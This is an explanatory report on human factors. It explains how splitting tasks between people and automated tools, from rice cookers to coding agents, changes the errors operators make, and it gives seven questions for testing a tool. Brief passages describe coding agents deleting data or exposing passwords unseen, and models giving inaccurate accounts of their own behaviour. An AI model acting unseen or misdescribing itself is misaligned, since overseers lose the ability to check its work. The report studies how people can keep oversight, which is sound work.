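# How Dividing Work Between People and Automated Tools Shapes the Errors Operators Make

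## Who carries a task's complexity, the user or the machine

When a person does a job with a machine, each does part of the work, as when a pilot shares the flying with an autopilot or a programmer shares the programming with an AI system that writes code. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with equipment, have treated this division as a separate question since about 1950, because it affects which mistakes people make as well as how much they get done.

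Some tools leave the difficult part of a task to a skilled user and increase what that user can do. Others handle it internally, so the task looks simple from outside. Users of the first kind need practised judgement and a steady hand, while users of the second need some way of noticing when a process they can't see has gone wrong. The difference is easy to miss because many products work one way in one function and the other way in the next.

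### One task done two ways

Someone cooking rice in a pot on a stove has to know how much water to add, when to turn down the heat and how to tell when the grains are done. With a rice cooker, they measure the rice and water and press a switch. They don't have to watch the pot because, in a basic model, a thermostat cuts the heat when the rice has absorbed the water. Until then, the free water keeps the bottom of the pot from getting much hotter than boiling point. Once it is gone, the temperature climbs and triggers the thermostat.

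The pseudonymous writer mxshn uses this pair and another from woodworking in *Do You Want the Complexity in the Tools or in Their Usage?*, a post on the online forum LessWrong. A chisel is a piece of steel that its owner can sharpen on a stone. All the difficulty is in using it, which means knowing where to set the edge, how much force to apply, and how a particular plank will behave. A router, a power tool whose spinning bit cuts grooves and shapes edges, is much easier to use, but few of its users could repair its mechanism and almost none could build it. mxshn borrows from probability theory to picture a fixed "complexity mass" that a designer can distribute differently between tool and user.

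Moving complexity into the tool has drawbacks, and mxshn lists several. The complex tool is harder to maintain and repair, and it does fewer things. A pot can cook rice, melt aluminium cans or, at a pinch, drive a nail, while a rice cooker makes rice and a handful of other dishes. Someone who works only with single-purpose machines gets less practice in deciding what to do with a tool, and makes fewer of the accidental discoveries that come from using one wrongly. mxshn fairly describes all this as observation and intuition, since the examples make the idea clear but do not establish that total complexity stays fixed.

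### What designers can move and what they can remove

The premise comes from *Living with Complexity*, in which the engineer and psychologist Donald Norman (2010) separates two words that most people use interchangeably. "Complexity" describes the world, where a thing or a task can have many interrelated parts, while "complicated" describes the state of mind of a person whom the thing confuses. An airliner's cockpit is complex because the crew must control the aircraft, navigate accurately, keep to a schedule and cope with whatever goes wrong, but trained pilots do not find it complicated. A designer can organise the cockpit's instruments well or badly but cannot just remove them, because the flight requires them.

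Norman's digital piano shows the opposite case. To save the sound settings, the player holds down the Split button and presses Chorus, then Metronome, then Rec. Norman and his wife have done this many times but never remember the sequence, and their first attempt fails even with the manual open. Nothing about music requires that sequence, so a better designer could have removed the difficulty without making any other part of the piano harder to use. Norman's claim that complexity has to go somewhere therefore applies only to the complexity that the task itself requires.

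Norman holds that making a technology simpler to use always makes the mechanism underneath more complex. Farnam Street's *Why Life Can’t Be Simpler* quotes him and illustrates the point with cameras. A professional may set white balance and shutter speed by hand, but when an amateur points and shoots, the camera sets them automatically.

Software designers know a similar idea as the law of conservation of complexity, which they credit to Larry Tesler, a computer scientist who worked at Xerox and Apple. Tesler's web page *The Law of Conservation of Complexity* gives the original wording, from about 1984. Every application has an "inherent amount of irreducible complexity", and the only question is whether the user, the application's developer or the developer of the underlying platform will deal with it. Later writers made the claim stronger. One restatement that Tesler collected, by Sean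 McGrath in 2005, compares the complexity of a business process to energy, which cannot be created or destroyed. In Farnam Street's version, a system's total complexity is likewise constant.

Tesler's original wording and the comparison with energy make different claims. Let *c* stand for the complexity that a task requires, *u* for the share that the user deals with, and *m* for the share that the machine and its makers deal with. Tesler's wording amounts to *u* + *m* ≥ *c*, which sets a minimum for the total, while the comparison with energy amounts to *u* + *m* = *c*, which fixes the total. Nobody has a unit for adding the two shares, although Norman suggests the time a person needs to learn something as a rough measure of its complexity. Even without a unit, the piano is evidence against a fixed total, because its owners deal with difficulty that the task never required.

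A reply to mxshn's post gives another counterexample. Its writer, who has used both powered and unpowered hand tools, reports having to know far more about how a power drill works than about a traditional hand drill to use it safely and well. The power drill is more complex and also more demanding to use, so *u* and *m* both go up. People accept this because it delivers more force, faster and with less effort. The writer adds that stand mixers and spoons compare in the same way.

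Someone in the thread replied by asking whether this still holds once the task includes a standard of quality, such as a straight cut rather than any cut. That supports part of the original idea, because sawing a straight line by hand takes long practice, and a power saw running along a guide makes most of that practice unnecessary. But the drill is still a counterexample. Someone who wants one ordinary hole in a soft board works faster with a power drill but has new things to think about, including which speed setting to use and the chance that the bit will jam and wrench the drill round. A machine can remove one difficulty for its user and add another, and which is larger depends on the particular task.

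The task itself may change too. In a 1998 column on Tesler's law, the interface designer Bruce Tognazzini paired the law with a rule that the time of a commute is fixed and only the distance varies. When a city builds faster roads, people move further out. When software makes a task easier, people take on a harder one, as they did when they moved from simple memo writers to full document processors. Tognazzini also says that the first web pages were easy to use, even though early browsers left nearly all the complexity with the user, because the pages did hardly anything. Norman makes the same point about a garage-door opener in a 2008 column for ACM Interactions, *Simplicity Is Not the Answer*. So a device may have only one button because it handles a lot of complexity or because its task was simple to begin with. And an employer who compares error counts from before and after bringing in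 a machine may be comparing two different jobs.

Some of the complexity that leaves the user moves to the people who make the product rather than into the machine. Norman traces coffee-making from boiling ground beans in a pot to machines that take one prepackaged pod per cup, with the grind and dose already set at a factory. The chance of error moves with the work. According to *ACME*, a USENIX conference slide, automation turns some operator errors into design errors, which are harder to detect and fix. Norman would add that the exchange is often a good one, because the computer systems in cars grow more complex every year and this hidden complexity makes driving simpler and safer.

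Of the restatements on Tesler's page, the one by Kay Hammer and Tina Timmerman (2007) is the most relevant to errors. They hold that designers can simplify a complex computation only by making less of it explicit. The user of the simpler system therefore sees less. A cook who misjudges the water can watch a pan on the stove run dry, but with a closed rice cooker discovers the mistake when the switch clicks.

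### Amplifying people and replacing them

Human factors researchers reached a similar distinction by starting from what happens to the person. In *The Many Meanings of AI*, an opinion article from the winter of 2021–2022, the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel describes technology through most of history as amplifying human abilities, such as strength with the lever, sight with the telescope, and calculation with the abacus. He thinks this worked well for physical abilities and less well for mental ones. By the mid-1940s, engineers were building partly self-controlling systems that ran too fast for an unaided person, and they responded by using more technology to do whatever people could not do well enough.

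In 1951 Paul Fitts, a psychologist working on air navigation and traffic control, asked which functions human operators should perform and which machines should perform. Hollnagel finds nearly the same thinking in the 2019 automation strategy of a group of European air traffic authorities. That strategy would leave routine work to the machine and challenging work to the controllers. Hollnagel objects that replacing functions one at a time does not guarantee that people will stay in control of the whole, and that it would be better to use computers to support what people already do well. He argues this from history and offers no measurements.

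Hollnagel had worked out the idea more fully with David Woods in their 2005 book *Joint Cognitive Systems*. *Cognitive systems*, a review of the book (Bade, 2008), describes its contrast between a tool and a prosthesis, which draws on the philosopher Don Ihde. A tool extends the body. The person acts on the world through it and still experiences the work directly, as a mechanic feels through a wrench that a thread is about to strip. A prosthesis stands between the person and the work and interprets one to the other, as a screen does for a control-room worker who knows a tank only as a number. The worker's understanding may then depend on how the screen presents the process, and Hollnagel and Woods call such understanding "representation-dependent shallow knowledge". They suggest that people may be more likely to use a computer as an interpreter when its functions are more sophisticated.

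They also make mxshn's remark about versatility more precise. An interface with a few menu items or icons is easier to use only in the situations its designer anticipated. In other situations, the operator has no way to explore how the system works or find another way to do the job. This limitation is harmless in the rice cooker's single switch because cooking rice seldom involves anything unexpected, but it matters in a chemical plant, where unexpected situations arise more often.

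Some critics object to the word "amplify". McCarty (2019), in *cognitive prosthetics, expert systems*, quotes a passage from *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), Edwin Hutchins's study of navigation aboard a large ship. In Hutchins's example, a navigator uses a calculator to work out speed from distance and time. The navigator has to remember the formula, rearrange it, match each quantity to a term, find the keys and press them in order. The calculator strengthens none of these abilities. It changes the problem, so the navigator needs different abilities or the same ones in a different order. The navigator seems more powerful if one looks only at the product of the work and not at how the task has changed. The objection is sound, and it explains the power drill rather well. A tool that increases what people can do may still require skills that they did not need before, and they can make errors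 in using those skills.

In this report, an *operator* is the person who uses or supervises a tool and is responsible for the result. An *extending tool* increases what a person can do while the person still directs each step and supplies the skill. *Complexity-hiding automation* performs steps of the task without showing the operator how. A *failure mode* is a characteristic way in which a tool, its operator, or the two together go wrong.

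By these definitions, a device's category does not depend on how much machinery it contains. The power drill is an extending tool, however intricate its motor and electronics, because the person holding it decides where the hole goes and feels the bit cut. mxshn's router is also an extending tool as long as someone guides it by hand. A computer-controlled router that cuts a shape from a drawing while its owner is in another room is complexity-hiding automation, although its cutting head may be nearly identical.

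*Function allocation* means deciding which parts of a task a person does and which a machine does, and Fitts's question is its classic statement. The term suggests that a task has separate parts that can be given to either party without changing the rest, an idea that Hutchins's calculator casts doubt on. *The ironies of human factors* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) goes further and traces the troubles of the whole field to its habit of viewing people as components of a work system, a mechanical analogy that it follows back to Newton and the eighteenth-century writer La Mettrie. The term remains useful because someone still has to decide what the machine will do, but that decision also changes the work left to the person.

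### The four stages of a task

In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed what is now the most widely used way to describe which parts of a task pass to the machine. They split a task into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage separately and to a different degree.

Without automated aids, a driver crossing a city for an appointment looks at the road, the clock and a paper map, estimates how long each route will take, picks one and drives it. The table shows how a phone or a car could take over some or most of each stage.

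| Stage | Some automation | Fuller automation |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | The phone shows the car's position and all reported traffic jams | The phone shows only the jams that affect this trip |
| Analysing it | The phone estimates the time for a route that the driver proposes | The phone estimates the time for every route and ranks them |
| Choosing an action | The phone offers three routes | The phone selects a route and changes it on the way without asking |
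| Carrying it out | The car keeps its lane and speed, and the driver handles the junctions | The car drives the whole route |

Filtering counts as fuller automation in the first row, even though the screen shows less, because the phone does more of the work by removing the traffic jams it classes as irrelevant. The driver cannot tell whether it removed the right ones.

The *degree of automation* is how much of a task the machine does, counting both how many stages are automated and how fully. Slides hosted by NASA illustrate this with an aid that helps pilots avoid collisions. At the lowest degree, the aid displays all nearby aircraft. At a higher degree, it displays only the one most likely to be a threat. At a later stage, it can suggest manoeuvres, such as climbing or turning left. At the highest degree, it chooses the manoeuvre, calls out "climb climb" and sometimes flies the manoeuvre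 as well.

Degrees of automation can be ranked but not measured. One arrangement has a higher degree than another if it automates at least as much at every stage and more at one of them. If each automates more than the other at some stage, ranking them takes judgment. For example, it is hard to rank a phone that picks the route for a driver in an old car against a lane-keeping car whose driver uses a paper map. Researchers usually count automation of the later stages as the higher degree. The ranking is useful because a higher degree tends to improve routine performance but make matters worse when the automation fails.

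A highly automated machine can still show the operator how it does its work. Suppose two navigation programs both select the route. One displays only an arrow, while the other also displays the routes it rejected and the expected delay on each. Both do the same share of the task, but a driver using the second program can notice that it is avoiding a road closure that ended last week. A designer can often make more of a machine's work visible without changing how much of the task it does.

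### Why the distinction applies to functions

Most modern products can't be classified as a whole as "a tool" or "automation". The labels apply to a function in use, meaning a particular machine doing a particular part of a task for a particular operator. A camera can set the exposure automatically while the photographer focuses by hand. The collision aid is a display for much of a flight and issues instructions for a few seconds of it.

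An AI system that works with program code can divide the work with its user in very different ways. Suppose a programmer is looking at the part of a billing program that calculates late fees and asks the system to explain it. The system describes what the code does. The programmer compares the description with the code, decides whether anything needs to change, makes any change and tests it. The system has done most of the analysis, but the programmer has made all the decisions and carried them out. Used this way, the system is close to an extending tool, and its typical failure is a wrong description, which the programmer can check against the code.

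Now suppose the programmer tells the same system to simplify the billing program and leaves it running overnight. It is now working as an AI agent, carrying out many steps towards a goal with little direction between them. It searches the files, works out what they do, selects the changes, makes them and runs the tests. In the morning the programmer finds a finished revision and a short summary. The machine has carried out all four stages, and the programmer won't see its reasons without going back through the record of the night's work. If the agent has misread the rule for late fees in a way that no test covers, the first person to notice may be a customer with the wrong bill. The vendor and the model are the same in both settings, and the misreading may be too, but in the first setting the programmer was in a position to catch it before it reached a customer.

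David Woods drew this contrast as early as 1985 in *Cognitive Technologies*, where he distinguished computers that aid a person's reasoning from computers that hand over a solution. But whether a system aids reasoning or hands over a solution also depends on the programmer's own skill. A manager who cannot read code has nothing to compare the explanation of the late-fee code with, so the explanation becomes the manager's only view of the program. Hollnagel and Woods called this relation a prosthesis, and it arises here even though the software has done exactly what it did for the programmer.

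## How to tell which kind of tool you are using

The same product can be an extending tool in one use and complexity-hiding automation in another, so the operator has to test it on the task they use it for. This takes about an hour. The operator spends fifteen minutes listing the task's steps and marking whether a person or the tool does each, and the rest answering seven questions.

1. Can I predict its next action?
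2. Would a novice and an expert get different results from it?
3. If I feed it a known fault, does the output look wrong?
4. Can I see its present state and what it did since I last looked?
5. Can I stop it and undo what it did?
6. Could I finish by hand in the time available?
7. If I rejected its answer, what would my grounds be?

This list combines separate findings from aviation, shipping, interface design and software engineering, and it has not been validated. No study shows that a machine with seven good answers causes fewer accidents than one with four, so a total score would mean nothing. Each answer is useful on its own because it points to a different kind of error. Any trial that involves a fault or a sudden stop should use a simulator, a training unit or a copy of the data.

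### Listing the steps

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, meant their four stages as a basis for deciding what to automate. The stages also work for describing a machine that someone has already bought. A nurse who uses an infusion pump, which pushes fluid into a vein at a set rate, might write:

- **Gathering information:** read the prescription (nurse), sense the pressure in the line (pump)
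- **Analysing it:** work out the rate (nurse), judge whether the line is blocked (pump)
- **Choosing an action:** set the rate (nurse), stop if the line is blocked (pump)
- **Carrying it out:** connect the line (nurse), push the fluid (pump)

Steps that the machine takes only after a person approves need their own mark. The textbook chapter *Automation* (Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta, 2025) sets out a ten-level scale that shows why. At level 5 the computer acts if the person approves, and at level 6 the person has a fixed time to veto the action before it goes ahead. An operator who does nothing therefore refuses the action at level 5 but consents to it at level 6. Operators can easily use a machine for months without knowing which level applies.

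The list should come from watching the work, because manuals leave things out. Lee and Seppelt report in *Human Factors in Automation Design* that mariners using paper charts check each other's plotting, mention what they are unsure of and train one another as they go. These habits aren't written into any procedure, and they can disappear when a crew switches to electronic charts. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with automation, agree with a critic that models based on stages of human information processing may not describe what operators do in complex systems. If a step fits two stages, the operator can put it under either, because the mark beside the step matters more than the stage.

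### Predicting its next action

The operator makes ten predictions, writing down each one before the machine acts and then comparing it with what the machine does. Each prediction should be a choice between two outcomes that both seem possible. "The autopilot will hold this altitude" is too easy a prediction during a steady cruise.

Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) reported a large experiment of this kind in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*. They showed each of 1,250 people a feed of political posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms, without explaining the ranking. The participants then predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher, first with feedback after each answer and then without it. Random guesses would be right 50% of the time.

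The researchers expected people to be able to predict an algorithm's rankings only if it met three conditions. The idea behind the ranking had to come readily to mind, it had to form a single concept, and the algorithm had to apply it much as a person would. Participants were right 85% of the time for algorithms that met all three conditions and 54% of the time for the others. The groups did not overlap, since participants were right 79.6% of the time on the hardest algorithm in the first group and 61.6% on the easiest in the second. The amount of computation mattered much less. People did well with a large language model that rated how factual a post sounded, but little better than chance with a ranking by the share of punctuation marks that were commas.

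Ten predictions are a small sample, but they can separate these two cases fairly well. Someone guessing between two outcomes has about a 5% chance of getting eight or more right, while someone who is right 85% of the time has about an 82% chance. Eight is therefore a reasonable pass mark, and a score of seven is a reason to make ten more predictions.

People can score well even when they misunderstand how a tool works. In the same experiment, 8% of participants scored at least 80% with an explanation that had little or nothing in common with the real algorithm. Many who saw posts ranked by likes thought that retweets, replies or views counted too, which gives correct predictions as long as posts with many likes also have many of the others. Two or three of the ten predictions should therefore concern unusual situations, in which things that normally occur together do not. For example, a driver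 could predict what the lane-keeping system will do where roadworks have left two sets of lines.

People who set a machine up themselves may be too optimistic about how it will behave. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), participants wrote instructions for an emotional-support chatbot and predicted how strongly these would bring out various traits. Their predictions correlated with the researchers' measurements of activity inside the model, but they overestimated desirable traits, such as empathy, and underestimated undesirable ones. If you write down your prediction before you test the machine, it is harder to forget that you were too optimistic.

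When a tool only produces answers and takes no actions, the operator needs to predict its mistakes. *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines a user's mental model as an understanding of what a system can and cannot do, including where it does and doesn't make mistakes. It describes an earlier experiment in which people estimated an AI system's accuracy over rounds of 12 trivia questions and earned more for closer estimates. An operator can try the same exercise by estimating a tool's accuracy over its next 12 answers and then checking them.

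Wrong predictions about what a tool will do are a warning sign of mode errors, in which someone takes an action that suits a different state of the machine. Decision Research's *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise* holds that pilots don't need the engineering details but must know how the automation obtains information, what it controls and what its targets are. A wrong prediction is worth tracing to its cause, which is often a misunderstanding of one of these three things.

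### Comparing a novice with an expert

One test is to have a beginner and an experienced operator do the same small job with the machine and then each explain the result. With a pot on a stove, their results will differ because a pot's "function resides in the user", as mxshn puts it. If the results are the same, the machine is supplying the skill that the beginner lacks.

Whether people can explain their work matters as much as whether the work is correct. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a small web game, a variation on tic-tac-toe. Half used an agent that edited their files directly. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Chatbot users who had scored higher on an earlier web programming quiz built more accurate games, but among agent users,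 novices did as well as experts. When the researchers then asked the students about their own code, those with higher quiz scores understood more in both groups, but the agent users understood much less overall.

When a beginner and an expert get equal results despite their unequal understanding, they are typically using automation that hides complexity. The beginner may produce good work but be unable to recognise bad work, and a supervisor can no longer judge an operator's competence from the output. Unequal results suggest an extending tool, with which most errors are the user's own slips and misjudgements.

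One small job may not show which kind of tool you are using, because directing an agent is itself a skill. *Waypoint* (2026) describes experienced developers as keeping control through detailed instructions and oversight, while novices swing between relying on agents too much and avoiding them. An experienced developer and a novice who do equally well on a web game could therefore perform differently on a longer or vaguer assignment.

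### Feeding it a known fault

The operator picks a fault whose effect they already know, introduces it, and checks only what they would normally check. They might disconnect the aerial of a training navigation set, enter the wrong drug concentration on a training pump, or give a coding system two contradictory requirements. Output that still looks normal is a sign of masked failure, in which a fault goes unnoticed because the machine compensates for it or still produces plausible results.

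Lee and Seppelt describe a clear case, the grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. The navigation system lost its satellite signal and switched to estimating the ship's position from speed and heading. For more than 24 hours, the electronic chart showed the ship on its intended course while the ship drifted miles away. If the crew had disconnected the aerial in harbour and watched the chart, they would have seen how little the screen changed when the signal was lost.

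*Principles of Collaborative Automation*, a talk by a software developer, describes an aircraft with a fuel leak. As the aircraft became unbalanced, the autopilot applied more and more rudder without warning that it was near its limit. The crew happened to notice that one tank was emptying even though the engines were drawing from the other. The talk recommends that a software service report not only whether it is running, but also when another service has failed and it is using a fallback.

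Being able to see one fault is weak evidence that others would be visible, so the best fault to test is the one the operator would least like to miss. Planted errors can also be used to measure how often reviewers notice mistakes, but that takes many trials and more than an hour.

### Seeing its state and history

The Flight Safety Foundation gives pilots three questions to keep in mind: what they told the aircraft to do, whether it is doing that, and what they planned for it to do next. An operator can try this with any machine by letting it run for ten minutes while they do something else. Then, without looking, they write down its present state, what it has done and what it will do next, and check each answer against the display and the record. When an answer is wrong, the operator may have missed information that was there, or the information may not have been there at all, in which case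 more attention would not have helped.

This is a rough version of a method researchers use to measure situation awareness, which is knowing what is happening, what it means and what will probably happen next. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), they freeze a simulation at unpredictable moments, question the operator and compare the answers with those of experts who know the full situation. In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), they ask questions while the work continues and also time the replies.

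In *Measuring Situation Awareness*, Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026) brought together 14 systematic reviews covering more than 477 studies and 38 measuring tools, and found the most evidence of validity for SAGAT. It detected an expected difference between conditions in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 that used it as intended. The figure for SPAM was 64%. These percentages assume that the expected differences were real, so in some cases they probably reflect the researchers' hypotheses as much as the tool. There is also little evidence that SAGAT gives consistent results. Still, it is far better supported than asking people how aware they feel. Such self-ratings mostly fail to match the answers to direct questions, and they seem to reflect confidence and workload.

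*Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* recommends clear questions about things that matter to the task, with answers that are plainly right or wrong. Operators can apply this to the questions they ask themselves, for example by asking "Which source is the position coming from?" rather than "Is the navigation all right?"

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) points out that when an AI agent runs a command it can delete data, and when it reads a file it can expose a password, without leaving any trace in the resulting code. A programmer who reads every changed line but never opens the record of commands has therefore checked only part of what the agent did.

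### Stopping it and undoing what it did

Stopping a machine and reversing what it did are separate abilities, and the operator should try both in the middle of a task. The obvious way to stop may not work. If a pilot pulls back the thrust levers on a Boeing 737-300 at 40 knots in its takeoff run with the automatic throttle on, the automatic throttle will advance them again unless the pilot also disconnects it.

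To check what can be undone, the operator goes back to the list of steps and marks the ones that nobody can reverse. A programmer can restore changed code with version control, software that keeps earlier copies of files, but nobody can take back a sent email or a dose a nurse has given. When a step can't be reversed, the operator can preview it instead. In the talk, the developer recommends separating decisions from their execution, as in programs with a "dry run" option that prints what they would do without doing it. *Waypoint* lists several coding agents with planning modes, including Claude Code and Codex, and treats the plan as a point at which the developer can take control.

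Developers want these controls but do not always use them carefully. Wu and colleagues asked 203 users of coding agents what would make them grant more autonomy. In more than half of the responses, users wanted agents that were bounded, observable or reversible. Yet 61% of the developers who carefully read most or all of the agent's code said they often let at least one kind of action through without looking closely. The figures are self-reported and the sample was not representative, but they are a reason to include an ordinary working day's approvals in the trial. A poor answer to this question suggests that errors could spread, or become permanent, before anyone acts.

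### Finishing by hand

An operator can test whether they could take over from a failed machine by doing one case without it and timing the work. They must also allow time to notice the failure and work out how far the machine got. They can take over in time only if these two steps and finishing the task take no longer in total than the failure takes to cause harm. Suppose a nurse takes one minute to notice that a pump has failed, two to work out how much the patient has received, and three to set up a drip. A six-minute interruption is harmless for ordinary fluids but may be too long for a drug that wears off in two or three minutes.

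Balepur and colleagues tested something similar by having their students extend the web game without the agent. Students who had used the agent before lost most of their earlier advantage. When the researchers controlled for the better code these students started from, they did worse than the students who had written their own.

The number of people matters as well as their skill. Lee and Seppelt report that automation lets a crew of 8 to 12 run a cargo ship or tanker that needed 30 to 40 people four decades earlier. Automation saves the most work on the open ocean and the least in port, so a captain should ask this question about the crew actually on board, in the busiest part of the voyage. If the answer is no, the crew may have trouble when the automation stops and may lose skills they don't use.

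### Grounds for rejecting an answer

An operator can test a tool by taking a recent answer they accepted and writing one sentence that could have justified rejecting it. A useful sentence refers to something outside the machine, such as a compass bearing on a lighthouse, a sum on paper or a test that the programmer wrote. If the operator can only write that the answer feels odd or that the machine gave a low confidence score, they have no independent check. They are then at risk of automation bias, which means relying on a machine's output instead of checking it themselves.

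Without such grounds, people rely on weaker ones. Lee and Seppelt report that trust in automation sometimes depends on the colours and layout of the interface. Knowing a machine's limits is a better basis for trust. Hornbæk and colleagues describe interviews with 21 pathologists who used a neural network to help diagnose prostate cancer. The pathologists wanted to know the network's strengths and weaknesses, what its designers had aimed for and what data they had trained it on. With that information, a pathologist can reject the network's result for a sample because its training data included few samples of that kind.

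Reviewing the output carefully may help, but it does not guarantee good grounds for judging it. In the web game study, agent users who accepted changes file by file averaged 0.777 out of 1 on questions about their code, while those who let changes through automatically averaged 0.615. The groups had only seven and six people, respectively, and the file-by-file group knew more to begin with. Even that group scored below the chatbot users' average.

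### Three pairs of tools

The table applies all seven questions to three pairs of tools. Each cell gives the answer for the extending tool first, then for the more automated one. These answers are typical and may differ for a particular model or operator.

| Question | Paper chart and satellite navigation | Hand-set drip and programmed pump | Code completion and coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Predict its next action? | Chart: nothing changes until someone plots it. Satellite: yes, until the signal fails | Drip: roughly, as flow varies with the bag's height. Pump: yes in steady running, less so for alarms | Completion: often, a few lines ahead. Agent: the aim, but not every file and command |
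| 2. Novice and expert differ? | Chart: greatly. Satellite: little in reading a position, more in doubting it | Drip: yes, in setting the flow. Pump: little on routine orders | Completion: yes, in choosing what to keep. Agent: little on small jobs, more in understanding |
| 3. Known fault looks wrong? | Chart: a bad bearing usually fails to meet the others. Satellite: the position may look normal | Drip: a blocked line stops the drops. Pump: a blockage sets off an alarm, but a wrong concentration may not | Completion: yes, to someone who can read the lines. Agent: the tests may pass and the summary read well |
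| 4. State and history visible? | Chart: yes, in timed pencil marks. Satellite: position yes, signal quality perhaps on another page | Drip: flow yes, history only if someone notes it. Pump: rate and volume given, often with a log | Completion: yes, on the screen. Agent: only with the record of its actions |
| 5. Stop and undo? | Both: easy to stop using, but nobody can undo the distance sailed | Both: easy to stop, but the fluid stays in the patient | Completion: delete the lines. Agent: restore the code, but perhaps not deleted data |
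| 6. Finish by hand in time? | Chart: already by hand. Satellite: only with charts and practice | Drip: already by hand. Pump: for ordinary fluids, but perhaps not for fast-acting drugs | Completion: usually. Agent: doubtful for a large, unfamiliar change |
| 7. Grounds for rejection? | Both: bearings, depth and landmarks, if someone checks them | Drip: the drop count. Pump: the volume left in the bag | Completion: reading the lines. Agent: reading the changes and running one's own tests |

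The medical column is based on how the equipment works, not on an experiment. In some pairs, the automated tool can do better on some questions. A pump holds its rate more steadily than a drip and keeps a better record, so the nurse can predict and inspect it more easily. However, it will follow a wrong instruction just as steadily.

The nurse can catch some wrong instructions with arithmetic. To give 1,000 millilitres in eight hours through tubing that releases 20 drops per millilitre, a drip needs 1,000 × 20 ÷ 480, or about 42 drops a minute. A pump needs a setting of 125 millilitres an hour. If someone enters 12.5 by mistake, the display will show a steady flow and no fault. But after an hour the nurse can see, without relying on the pump, that the bag has lost only 12.5 millilitres instead of 125.

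*Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) compared tools similar to the software pair. Twenty students who regularly used GitHub Copilot, which completes code and answers questions, did similar tasks with Copilot and with an agent called OpenHands. They completed 25% of tasks correctly with Copilot and 60% with the agent. For correct solutions, the agent cut the user's own time from 25.1 minutes to 12.5. But 55% said they understood Copilot's output better, a difference that fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.07).

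The students mostly used Copilot's chat to get their first version of the code, so the study did not test code completion alone. It was also done in spring 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since. The change in who did which tasks will probably hold up better than the success rates. The students set up the software environment and ran the code themselves when they used Copilot, but with the agent they mostly left both to the machine and asked it afterwards what it had changed.

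### Signs that mislead

People can easily assume that a task is simple because the screen is simple. Lee and Seppelt observe that automation often removes easy physical work and leaves complex mental work that looks easy, so organisations cut back on training. They cite a US Coast Guard examination for certifying radar operators, in which 75% of the items tested skills that new equipment had made unnecessary. The equipment let operators follow more ships, so they needed a better grasp of the rules of navigation and of the automation itself, but the examination gave too little weight to both.

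A tool's explanation of its own behaviour can be fluent but wrong. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared language models' descriptions of their own behaviour with what they did. Other models' answers about themselves predicted a given model's behaviour better than its own answers did (+0.35 against +0.24 on the paper's measure). Answers about capable AI agents in general predicted behaviour about as well as answers about the particular model. The explanations seem to reflect general knowledge of how AI systems behave. An operator can still use an explanation to make predictions, by writing down what it implies and checking whether that happens.

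A long trouble-free record can make a tool seem more reliable than it has been shown to be. Lee and Seppelt see the *Royal Majesty* grounding as an example of a general tendency to rely too much on automation that is usually reliable. After *n* independent uses without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence, so 300 good results are compatible with one failure in every hundred uses. That limit holds only if future conditions resemble past ones. A crew that has never lost the satellite signal has no record of how the tool performs without it.

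An update can change how a tool behaves without changing what the screen looks like, so an old record of its behaviour may no longer apply. *Strangers to Themselves* describes an example in which training a model on records of its own behaviour made it better at predicting that behaviour but also changed the behaviour. An operator who keeps the ten predictions, with the date and software version, can repeat them after each update in a few minutes.

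Finally, a tool may be transparent to its builder and opaque to everyone else. In the talk, the developer points out that programmers can inspect and alter their own tools, which most operators cannot do. Popowski and colleagues make a related point about concepts. A specialist in free speech law may understand an algorithm that applies US hate speech law as one familiar idea, while anyone else may see a jumble of rules. The builder is therefore the wrong person to answer the seven questions. When an installation script stalls at night, its writer can read the source, but the colleague on duty may see only a progress bar, so the colleague should make the ten predictions.

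## Errors to expect from tools that extend the user

An extending tool increases the effect of whatever its user does, including errors. A power saw cuts through a plank faster than a handsaw, so it also cuts further past the pencil line before the user can stop it.

If a tool that measures out or delivers a quantity turns an input *x* into an effect *G* × *x*, an error of *d* in the input becomes an error of *G* × *d* in the effect. For example, if a nurse needs 0.6 milligrams of morphine, the nurse draws up 0.3 millilitres from a stock that contains 2 milligrams per millilitre, or 0.06 millilitres from a stock five times as strong. Drawing up 0.02 millilitres too much adds 7% to the dose with the weaker stock and 33% with the stronger one. Errors in typed commands have less regular effects, because one wrong character may change nothing or may send the command to a different machine.

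### Slips and mistakes

A *slip* is an action that the person did not intend. Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, examined about 1,000 recorded incidents. In one of his examples, a driver sets out for a fish shop just off the usual way home, misses the turn and drives home instead. A *mistake* is a wrong intention that the person carries out as planned.

In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, the psychologist James Reason gives medical examples of slips and mistakes. A doctor who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has made a slip. A doctor who uses the wrong formula to adjust an antibiotic for a patient with kidney disease has made a mistake, and so has a junior doctor who does not know that such patients need an adjustment.

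An extending tool passes on both kinds of error, but the operator has a better chance of noticing a slip. If a doctor means to enter 0.5 on a calculator and enters 5, the answer is ten times too large and may look odd. But if the doctor correctly enters the wrong formula, the answer is what that formula should give. Norman explains the difference by noting that people monitor themselves by comparing what they are doing with what they meant to do. This comparison doesn't reveal an error when the intention itself is wrong.

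The comparison can also miss a slip if it checks the wrong thing. In another of Norman's examples, a driver wanted a passenger to adjust the wing mirror but asked for the "window" instead, and repeated the request through several confused exchanges. Norman suggests that the driver was checking whether the word came out properly, which it did.

### A mistyped command at Amazon

Many websites keep their files in S3, a storage service run by Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* describes how one command stopped S3 in the company's Northern Virginia region on 28 February 2017.

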